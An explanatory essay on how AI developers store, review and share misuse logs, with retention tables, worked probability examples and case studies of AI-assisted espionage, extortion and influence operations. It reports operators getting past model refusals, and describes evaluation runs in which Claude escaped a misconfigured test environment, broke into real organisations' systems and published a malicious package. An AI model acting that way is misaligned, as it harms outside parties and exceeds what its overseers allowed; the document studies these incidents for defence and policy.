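# Should AI developers keep and share records of misuse for threat research?

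## What is a misuse log, and how long do AI developers keep one?

A misuse log is an AI developer's stored record of model use that it suspects, or has determined, broke its rules, together with any attached account data and classifier scores. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories such as "probably fraud", and its score shows how strongly an item fits the category. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI store some of what people type into their models and some of what the models return. Much of this material is ordinary work and conversation, but some comes from people who want help with fraud, hacking, weapons or the abuse of others.

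Developers use misuse logs to ban accounts and trace attackers. Researchers use the same records for threat research, which studies who misuses a technology, how, and with what effect, in order to defend against it. The logs also hold personal data, much of it about people who did nothing wrong, such as users whom a classifier wrongly flagged or people named in someone else's prompt. People therefore disagree about how long a developer should keep the logs and whether anyone outside the company should see them.

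### From a flag to a stored record

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email that looks like it came from a hospital's payroll office, names six employees to address it to, and then asks for a login page to go with it. The user may be starting to steal passwords, or may be a security trainer preparing a drill that the hospital ordered.

Software examines conversations before any person does. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that can run at the same time during a conversation, each a version of the company's model, Claude, adapted to detect one type of harm. When a classifier finds a likely violation, it flags the conversation as possible misuse. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also names blocklists, user reports and hash-matching as means of detection. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a computer recognise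 copies without anyone sharing the file itself. Developers use hashes mainly against child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Some consequences follow within seconds, without human involvement. Anthropic can steer the model's reply away from the harmful part by adding instructions, or stop the reply altogether. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans accounts only in "a very limited set of circumstances", according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The person asking for the payroll email might see only a refusal.

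A reviewer may then read the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. This context would help them distinguish the trainer, who may have mentioned the drill ten messages earlier, from the thief, who may have requested the same email for forty other hospitals. Under Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API (the interface through which other firms build on Google's models), a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity" may go to manual review, where reviewers confirm or correct the classifier's label. Microsoft may sample a customer's prompts and responses once its system detects signs of abuse. Other AI models review the sample by default, and Microsoft employees do so where necessary.

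Many violations can't be detected from a single exchange. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose an account whose requests look harmless one at a time. OpenAI also looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", according to its October 2025 threat report, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Developers need past conversations to make these comparisons, which is the main practical reason for keeping them.

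If the suspicion holds up, the developer acts on the account. Google first sends an email, then imposes temporary limits, then suspends the account, and finally closes it. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the level of violations across the customer's entire account, so a firm can receive a warning because of a few users of its product. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That figure doesn't measure harmful conversations, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists an unsupported location as a ground for a ban. In the same six months, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about a tenth as many. Nobody outside the company knows the error rate among people who never appealed. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges that the company's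 detection produces both false positives and false negatives, so the suspicions recorded in a misuse log vary widely in strength.

By now the developer holds the hospital conversation, the six names, a set of scores, the account details and a note of its staff's decision. It may keep all of these records inside the company until they expire, or disclose some of them. OpenAI's reviewers, for instance, can go to the police when they judge that a user poses an imminent threat to other people.

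### What the word "log" covers

Arguments about "the logs" often run together records that differ a good deal in what they are good for and whom they expose.

The broadest is the abuse-monitoring log, the record of ordinary traffic that a developer keeps for a time so that it can look for misuse there. OpenAI generates one by default for all use of its API, and it may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Analysts can go back through it for an attack that no classifier caught at the time. It is also the log in which the innocent are most numerous, because nobody has to do anything suspicious to be in it. (Firms that build on a model may keep logs of their own as well. Google's *Data logging and sharing* treats those as the customer's property, separate from anything Google holds for abuse monitoring.)

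Flagged full records are a much smaller set. A full record contains the prompts and responses themselves, not data derived from them, and it shows what the user wanted, how they tried to get it and whether the model helped. It is the most informative material for research and also the most intrusive for the six hospital employees. It can also carry an information hazard, which is the risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm. For example, a prompt that got past a model's safeguards may work for the next person who reads it. Flagged records also have uses beyond enforcement. Under Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy, as reproduced by the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, the company will use flagged conversations to improve its models even when the user has opted out of training. Google rules out training on the data it logs for abuse monitoring.

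Account metadata covers who used the service and from where. In Europe, xAI lists account data and technical usage data, along with the content itself, among the data it processes to detect illegal activity and breaches of its terms. Analysts can use this metadata to connect several accounts to one operator, but it also links conversations to named people. Removing it often leaves pseudonymised data, which is personal data that could still be linked to a person even though its direct identifiers have been replaced. The payroll email, for example, would still name the hospital and its staff.

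Classifier scores contain hardly any content. They help a developer spot repeat violations and measure how well its detection works. However, a score alone flags misuse without including the evidence for it.

AI developers produce indicators and case reports for others to use. An indicator is a technical trace of an attacker that others can search for, such as a domain, an IP address or a file hash. Here it would be the web address of the false login page, which the hospital could block without reading the chat. A case report is a written account of one misuse operation, which analysts compose from the full records. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including an organised crime group reportedly based in Cambodia. Bystanders appear least in this material, but readers see only what the company's analysts chose to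 include.

### How long developers keep the records

The most common period in the companies' terms is 30 days, but it does not always start at the same point. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer plans, the 30 days begin when a user deletes a chat, and chats that are not deleted are kept. OpenAI applies the same rule to ChatGPT. For businesses that use Anthropic's models through an API, the period begins when Anthropic receives or generates the text, under *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

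Google has separate rules for its app, its API and its cloud service, and the cloud rules distinguish between ordinary models and the most capable ones. The figures for the Gemini app come from ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and the xAI clause comes from another ConductAtlas record. Meta's figures come from a disclosure for its AI glasses and a privacy notice for its Quest headsets, so they cover devices, not text chats.

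| Service | Ordinary period | When the developer may keep more, or for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer plans | Deletion within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Up to 2 years if flagged; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, API | Deletion within 30 days of receipt or generation | Same periods for flagged chats and scores |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT consumer plans | Deletion within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Legal or security reasons |
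| OpenAI, API | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days | Legal duty, or reasonable necessity to prevent harm |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | None stated |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log unless flagged | Flagged prompts up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, frontier and "Advanced AI" models | Up to 30 days | None stated |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if a human reviewed the chat |
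| Microsoft Foundry | No storage for automated review | Sample kept for human review; no period stated |
| xAI | Deletion within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Legal, compliance or safety purposes |
| Meta, Quest headsets | Stored voice transcripts up to 1 year | None stated |
| Meta, AI glasses data | No fixed period | "Case-by-case" decision |

Anthropic may delete a flagged chat after two years and keep the classifier's score for another five. Once the chat is deleted, nobody can reread it to check whether the classifier was right.

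The right-hand column matters more than the middle one for threat research, and most of its entries are open-ended. Beyond its fixed periods, Anthropic may keep chats "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy". OpenAI may keep API logs for longer than 30 days where this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". Such clauses make sense because an investigation into a criminal network may take more than a month. But they let the company decide how long to keep records when someone is under suspicion, and the terms set no maximum. A court can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. Data-protection law, by contrast, restricts retention through data minimisation (a company may process only the personal data needed for a stated purpose) and storage limitation (it may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the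 purpose requires).

Retention periods also change. In September 2025, Google's *Abuse monitoring* gave a period of 30 days for flagged prompts on its cloud service, a third of the present maximum. Microsoft's page on its OpenAI service once promised storage for up to 30 days. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a customer, Simon (2025), noticed that the sentence was gone and asked on the company's forum whether the policy still applied. A limit of "up to" 30 days also doesn't oblige a developer to keep anything. In July 2026 xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, was criticized because its coding tool had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, responded that the company would delete all user data uploaded until then (Axios, *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, 2026). Taken literally, that would include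 any evidence of misuse.

Business customers with confidential material can often negotiate stricter limits on what a developer stores. Under a contract term called zero data retention (ZDR), the developer does not store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI grants ZDR on application and makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs but still lets product features store the data they need. Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans incoming images for CSAM and keeps suspected images for manual review. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw ZDR from particular customers on particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic has gone further, requiring 30 days' retention for every customer of its most capable models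 since June 2026. This change, set out in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, has been controversial.

### Keeping and sharing

A developer that has kept a record still has to decide whether to share it, and there are four groups it might share it with.

Other developers have an interest in these records because a person banned by one company can open an account with another. In older industries, organisations in the same sector exchange threat information through a body called an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). In cloud services, the company that stores the data may or may not share it with the model's developer. Microsoft stores flagged samples from customers who use OpenAI's models on its platform, but does not make them available to OpenAI. Google requires customers who want Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its cloud to enable sharing of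 their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true if Anthropic examines the data there, with "sharing" meaning access rather than a second copy.

Outside researchers could test a company's account of its own misuse problem. The usual safeguards are to admit only vetted researchers, whom a regulator or company has approved for access to restricted data, and to require them to work in a secure enclave, a controlled environment where they can analyse the data but not take it away.

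Developers give records to governments when legally required to, and sometimes without a legal demand. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allows disclosure to authorities, police or "other third parties" if the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or address illegal activity, among other grounds. The public gets case reports and statistics. Attackers can read these too, so analysts have to leave out anything that would serve as instructions.

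Different recipients need different information, and few of them need the full record. In the hospital case, the developer could send the false login address to the hospital the same afternoon, then delete the conversation, and publish a paragraph about the scheme a month later. But after the deletion, no one could check the prompts if the user turned out to be the trainer and protested, or if a researcher doubted the published paragraph. If the developer shared the full record instead, it could still delete its own copy at any time, but it could not be sure of recalling the one it had handed over.

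## What do kept logs reveal that other evidence does not?

Developers keep past conversations mainly because a single message seldom proves misuse. Their analysts can combine weak signs from weeks of conversations. They can also read what an attacker planned and what went wrong, which victims and outside investigators often cannot learn.

### Adding up weak signs

In an example with invented numbers, one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, and a misuser is twice as likely as anyone else to send a certain kind of request. Before an account sends any requests, the odds that it belongs to a misuser are 1 to 9,999. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability using evidence, each such request doubles those odds if the requests are independent. Requests are independent if, for a given sender, one gives no clue to whether another will follow.

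| Independent requests | Odds that the account is a misuser's | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 2 to 9,999 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 5 | 32 to 9,999 | about 1 in 300 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9,999 | about 9% |
| 14 | 16,384 to 9,999 | about 62% |

The developer learns little from one request. If it banned every account at that point, it would shut out about 5,000 innocent people for each misuser. After fourteen requests, the account is more likely than not a misuser's, but nearly four in ten accounts with that record would still belong to innocent people, so somebody needs to read the conversations before the developer acts.

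A short retention period weakens this method. A misuser who sends one such request a week takes three months to reach fourteen. If the developer deletes each request after 30 days, the log never contains more than five of them, and the probability never rises above about 1 in 300. The developer could keep a running score instead of the text, which would be enough for the multiplication, but a reviewer could not check the result.

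The method also fails if the fourteen requests come from fourteen accounts, because each account stays at 1 in 5,000 until somebody connects them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, describes a fake-news operation in Bangladesh that one person ran through 29 accounts.

Real requests are rarely independent, so the simple sum can be badly wrong. The security trainer from the hospital example might send ten suspicious-looking requests in one afternoon, all for the same drill. After the first request, the other nine are likely whether the sender is a trainer or a thief, so they add almost no evidence. If the other nine follow automatically from the first, all ten count as one request and the probability stays at 1 in 5,000. If the ten fall into three batches, each with its own cause, they count as three requests and the probability is about 1 in 1,250. A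 developer that treated all ten as independent would get 9%, which is more than a hundred times too high.

Related requests can also reveal more together than separately. Many people ask for a list of hospital staff, a copy of a login page or a program that sends bulk email, but few honest users need all three for the same hospital on the same day. Scoring each request separately would miss this pattern, so an analyst has to read the requests together.

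### What developers have found in their own records

Anthropic's report, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

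One of the weapons cases closely matches the hospital example. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, spreading the work over many sessions, and no single session revealed its purpose. By putting the sessions together, Anthropic's investigators identified three weapons programmes. They also learned that the group had test-fired a guided rocket and that the test had apparently failed, because members returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic could have identified the account as suspicious from a classifier score, but it needed the conversations to learn about the failed test.

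In the report's main espionage case, a group used Claude to build and maintain its hacking tools, set up the websites and servers behind its deceptive emails, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic judged that the group's methods fit public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and think tanks, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

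In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers had already published a report on one of the group's methods, which reached targets through hotel guest WiFi. But Anthropic drew its list of targets from the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as its live operations, so the list may include organisations that never had an intruder to detect. The investigators could also see that automated workflows did most of the work and that human operators stepped in mainly to refine them. A victim who finds malicious software on a server can study what it does, but can't easily tell how much of the attack a person carried out.

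In the extortion cases, the records were useful because they connected the victims. Anthropic found several clusters of activity that it attributes to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, it then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations, using AI agents for nearly all the work. Each organisation could at best have discovered its own loss, but Anthropic had records of what the attackers did across several break-ins. Anthropic says it contacted victims, authorities and other companies.

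The extortion cases also show that account metadata can mislead. Some of the affiliates stole AI access keys from their victims and used them to run further attacks, in one instance for about three weeks. In Anthropic's records, this activity appeared under the keys' rightful owners, so an analyst with only the metadata would have suspected a victim. Even the full records need careful reading, because attackers boast. After breaking into an energy company, the operators claimed they could control the car chargers in its customers' homes, and Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

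In its surveillance cases, Anthropic also admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". In one case, Claude refused a request but later complied, and in another it complied over many sessions. Nobody could have learned this from the domains and IP addresses the company shared with others.

OpenAI's most recent threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), gives an even stronger reason to read the conversations themselves. It covers a Russian influence operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI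 did not see them use it for campaign material.

The centre's local employees apparently had no idea that they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was their own research. An outsider who checked the articles for signs of AI writing would probably have found little, and interviewing the staff might have removed any remaining suspicion. But OpenAI held copies of the reports in which the operators described the centre's work to their superior. Such reports are better evidence of who ran the operation and what they wanted than of how well it went, because people who report to a superior have a motive to exaggerate their successes.

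Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines Google's records from its Gemini models with break-in investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant and the group's own research. Its findings include the first zero-day exploit (an attack through a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about) that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that discovering the exploit may have prevented this. A later instalment, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers the misuse of tools that Google does not make. Combining sources improves case reports, because analysts can compare what an attacker asked for with what turned up on a victim's machines, but it also makes it harder to judge how much the kept conversations contributed.

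### What outsiders learn when they hold the records

Researchers outside the AI developers have also read attackers' conversations. AI coding tools store a history of prompts on the user's own computer. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, collected a large number of these histories from hackers for a study in August 2026. The hackers had exposed them online by mistake, and they came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

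Talos found that the benefit of AI depended heavily on a hacker's existing skill. Novices could produce malicious tools that worked, but had trouble fixing or improving them. Experts built far more capable systems, including automated searches for unknown software flaws. The researchers could tell novices from experts because they followed the conversations. One operator was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic from hijacked devices, and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. His questions to the model showed that he barely understood the code it wrote for him. A defender who saw only the finished tool might have taken him for a competent programmer.

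Talos also concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection across the products it examined, a finding that a developer has little reason to advertise. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge failures in particular cases, but an outside team with records from several companies' tools could compare those tools.

What Talos could conclude depended on which files it happened to recover:

- In a campaign to steal passwords and access keys, it had the operator's standing instructions to the AI, the tools and the output, but no conversation. It could count 9,180 hosts on the target list and 54 targets from which the operator had collected data, but could not follow how the operator and the AI had worked together.
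- On a server used to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, it found AI conversations, but nothing in them that connected the AI to the mining software.
- In a bulk email operation, the logs confirmed that the AI had drafted a set of promotional messages, but not that anybody had sent them.

Even a complete set of conversations did not always show whether an operator's work was authorised. Talos had 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking operator in which the AI probed Brazilian shopping and healthcare sites for weaknesses. Some evidence suggested that the operator was a consultant whom the owners had hired to test their security, but other evidence suggested otherwise, and the researchers could not tell which was right. A developer's reviewers face the same difficulty, and they also have to decide whether to ban the account.

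Files from the attacker's side can nonetheless show activity that a developer's log misses. When one model refused a Spanish-speaking operator's request, the operator switched to another model without such restrictions and carried on. The first model's developer would have had a record of the refusal, which looks like a success, but Talos could see what the operator did next.

Victims sometimes recover such files too. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* began after an attacker took over a server belonging to a friend of the research team and used it to attack others. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the attacker's working folder, which contained records of the attacker's sessions with Claude and Codex.

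In the best-known case of this kind, attackers targeted a municipal water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico from December 2025 to February 2026. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, published a study of the attack in May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the study drew on 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts written by an AI. Claude handled the planning and most of the technical execution, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote output in Spanish. The attackers got deep into the utility's office network but failed to reach the systems that control its physical equipment. Dragos concluded that they had not set out to attack industrial equipment, and that the AI had helped them recognise it and look for a way in.

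Because the attackers used two companies' models, neither company's log would have contained the whole attack. OpenAI told the magazine that it had banned the accounts, but it also pointed out that summarising large amounts of data is "inherently dual use", meaning that defenders do it as well as attackers. A request to summarise a batch of documents may look like office work until someone learns that the other company's model helped to steal them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Developers sometimes fill such gaps for each other. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of false political posts in Kenya.

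Outside research groups such as Talos and Dragos have produced serious threat research without a developer's cooperation. But they depend on luck to find attackers who were careless or whose victims called for help, and they are likely to miss the most disciplined groups. They also can't search for other accounts that behave the same way, which a developer can do in an afternoon once it knows what to look for.

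### A search through old test runs

The clearest example of stored records exposing something nobody had noticed comes from a search that involved no wrongdoing by users. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching the stored records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results.

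The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In the tests, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

In four of the six runs, the model attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. In the remaining run, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it identified the company as real.

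Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its search. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything before it wrote to them. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the search, so deleting test runs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence of them before anyone looked.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate independently, Anthropic found runs that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software scanned all of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic found the missed runs only because it was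 preparing to share its records, so outside scrutiny had improved the result before METR began its work.

Keeping the full transcripts also allowed Anthropic to correct its interpretation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude kept calling its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, after restarting the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that Claude had been reading the evidence in a biased way and acting recklessly. A score or a short case report from July would have preserved the mistaken explanation without the material needed to test it.

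Most of this does not apply directly to records of what users do. Test runs contain no customers' conversations, so Anthropic could keep and search hundreds of millions of them without reading anyone's private messages, although the runs did pick up some outsiders' data, such as the rows from the real company's database. The developer had also set the tasks and knew what should happen in them, and nobody was trying to hide. Any contact with the open internet was a warning sign because the tests were supposed to have none, whereas customers' agents connect to the internet all day for ordinary reasons. The search is good evidence for keeping test records, and for rechecking stored records when a new kind of incident comes to light. It is weaker evidence for keeping users' conversations, because searching those would be less accurate and would intrude on many more people.

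### How far to trust the published cases

Almost everything the public knows from misuse logs comes from cases that developers chose to report. Anthropic acknowledges that the operations in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Readers therefore learn much more about unusually ambitious attackers than about ordinary fraudsters. A company may also have an interest in the subjects it picks. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that claimed AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if people associate complaints about them with a foreign government. Its description of the campaign may be entirely accurate, but OpenAI decided which campaigns to write about, and no outsider can check its logs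 for what it left out.

Some findings can be checked from outside, at least in part. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in an August 2026 case, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a think tank, and that several researchers say the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates. Anthropic found a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched text from Claude word for word. Anthropic also investigated a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

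These checks work best for influence operations, which have to publish something to succeed. They also help where Anthropic admits its own view ends, once an operation's content goes live. Espionage and weapons work give outsiders much less to compare, so readers have to take Anthropic's word for the Yemeni group's failed rocket test.

The case reports also don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic could give a rate for its test runs because it knew how many it had searched, but the case reports describe only selected operations and provide no total from which to calculate a rate. If next year's report contains twice as many cases, attackers may have become more active, or Anthropic may have hired more investigators. The company's total of banned accounts doesn't give the rate of misuse either, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons. Because the rate is unknown, the figure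 of one misuser in 10,000 in the example above is invented, and a developer that guessed it wrongly would misjudge every account it scored.

Some security professionals go further and dismiss the reports as marketing. The market-research firm Forrester accepts much of this criticism in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, an undated commentary that predates Anthropic's September report. It says businesses hesitate to buy AI they don't trust, and a report in which the developer detects an attack, stops it and improves its safeguards is designed to reassure them. But Forrester still considers the reports useful because they contain evidence that only the model providers can see. It argues that security teams will be less prepared if they ignore this evidence.

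The reply is mostly right, though Talos, OALABS and Dragos have since shown that providers are not quite the only ones who can observe misuse. A commercial motive does not make a published case false, but it suggests that the cases a developer noticed too late, or not at all, are likely to be missing. Anthropic's report has in its favour that it admits failures and discloses four break-ins that the victims had not detected and that did not help Anthropic's reputation. But a company that admits some failures may still have others. A security team can act on a published domain or file hash without knowing whether cases are missing, but a legislator cannot judge whether AI crime is growing without knowing this.

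Even an honest and complete report would leave out misuse that doesn't involve the developer's servers. Anyone can download certain models and run them on their own machines, where no company logs their use. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to engineer a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept running after Anthropic banned his account. Anthropic's records contain much about how he built it but nothing about whom the service has watched with it since.

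## What harm can kept logs do to the people in them?

To find one person like the consultant in Mali, a developer has to search the conversations of many people who are nothing like him. Once the developer has stored these conversations, a thief, a court, the police or a buyer of the company may obtain them.

### Who is in a misuse log

As an invented example, suppose a developer has 100 million users, 10,000 of them misusers, and logs everyone its classifier flags. The classifier catches 95% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The log then contains 9,500 misusers and 499,950 people who did nothing wrong, so fewer than 2% of the people in it are misusers.

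Catching more misusers would hardly change this. Even if the classifier caught all 10,000, they would make up less than 2% of the log, because there are 9,999 innocent users for every misuser and the classifier wrongly flags one in 200 of them. For misusers to make up half the log, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 10,500. If misuse were more common, at one user in 1,000, and the error rate stayed at one in 200, misusers would make up about 16% of the log.

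Reviewing the flagged conversations helps far more. Suppose reviewers clear 95% of the innocent people they examine, but also 10% of the misusers. The table shows the results after one review and after a second review of the conversations still flagged.

| Stage | Misusers in the log | Innocent users in the log | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 9,500 | 499,950 | 1.9% |
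| After one review | 8,550 | about 25,000 | about 25% |
| After two reviews | 7,695 | about 1,250 | about 86% |

The developer misses 1,805 misusers in the process, and a person or an AI model has to read half a million innocent people's conversations. At five minutes each, the first review would take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 20 people. This helps explain why Microsoft has AI models review its samples by default.

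The table's figures are also optimistic, because they depend on the two reviews making unrelated mistakes. The classifier and both reviewers could misjudge the security trainer's payroll email for the same reason. A review only shrinks the log if the developer deletes the conversations that its reviewers clear. Anthropic's two-year limit, for example, applies to chats that its systems have flagged, whether or not a person has confirmed the flag.

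*Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a sense of real error rates. It reports tests of classifiers that block questions about chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers stopped more than 95% of a set of artificial attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Those numbers are close to the invented ones, but they are rates per message, and each person sends many messages. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of innocent conversations, and its errors were independent, someone who had 100 innocent conversations would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

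Anthropic overturned about one ban for every ten appeals. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 were mistakes. The real number is probably lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, although some innocent people will have moved to another chatbot instead of appealing.

None of these counts include people who never used the model. The six hospital employees appear in the log whether the sender is a thief or a trainer, so flagging the sender correctly doesn't help them. They didn't agree to the developer's terms, have no account to appeal from, and probably don't know the record exists. When attackers use a model to sort stolen files, the log may also hold the victims' data.

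Users who are wrongly flagged are unlikely to be a random sample. Nurses ask about overdoses, novelists ask about poisons, and people in violent relationships ask how someone might track a phone. A misuse log therefore probably contains more sensitive material than the same number of ordinary chats. Each chat in the log is also marked as suspected misuse, and a leaked conversation about poison looks worse beside a high score for "weapons".

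### Theft and accidental exposure

The cases in the rest of this section involve ordinary chats, and many involve intermediaries, which are companies that stand between the user and the developer. None is a theft of a developer's misuse log. The cases are good evidence of what can happen to stored conversations, but they don't show how often a large developer loses its own.

In October 2026 Cybernews found 17.6 million files in an online storage folder that anyone could open. The folder belonged to 302.ai, an intermediary that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), it held more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, responses and timestamps. Some included users' dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. Others came from a customer-support chatbot run by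 a manufacturer of sex dolls, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai. The company took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it, and the researchers found no sign that criminals had copied them.

A larger exposure came from Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to other companies' models. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a misconfigured database gave an independent researcher access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The files contained each user's complete chat history.

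Shorter retention would have reduced the damage in both cases, because a person who opens a store of old conversations gets only what the company has not yet deleted. It helps less against a thief who stays, copying everything in the store on the first day and then each day's new records until somebody notices. If traffic is steady, the thief gets conversations covering the retention period plus the length of the break-in. For a 120-day break-in, that is 850 days' worth if the company keeps conversations for two years, and 150 days' worth if it keeps them for 30 days. If the company stores nothing, the thief can still get 120 days' worth by copying messages as they arrive.

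Dragos, the firm that investigated the attack on the Mexican water utility, has since documented thefts of this kind. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) presents the results. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts containing bait to widely used AI services, including inference providers, which are companies that run models for others. The bait in each prompt was a unique web link and unique login credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If a person or program used either one, Dragos knew which prompt they had read.

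The researchers found attackers inside three providers, none of which had noticed. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest break-in, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the provider had rejected before a model processed them. This indicates that the attackers were copying traffic where it arrived, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The providers were also handling real customers' requests then, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

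Some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). The mark didn't protect them because, as Moore wrote, the attacker was already inside, and took the prompts before they would have been stored or discarded.

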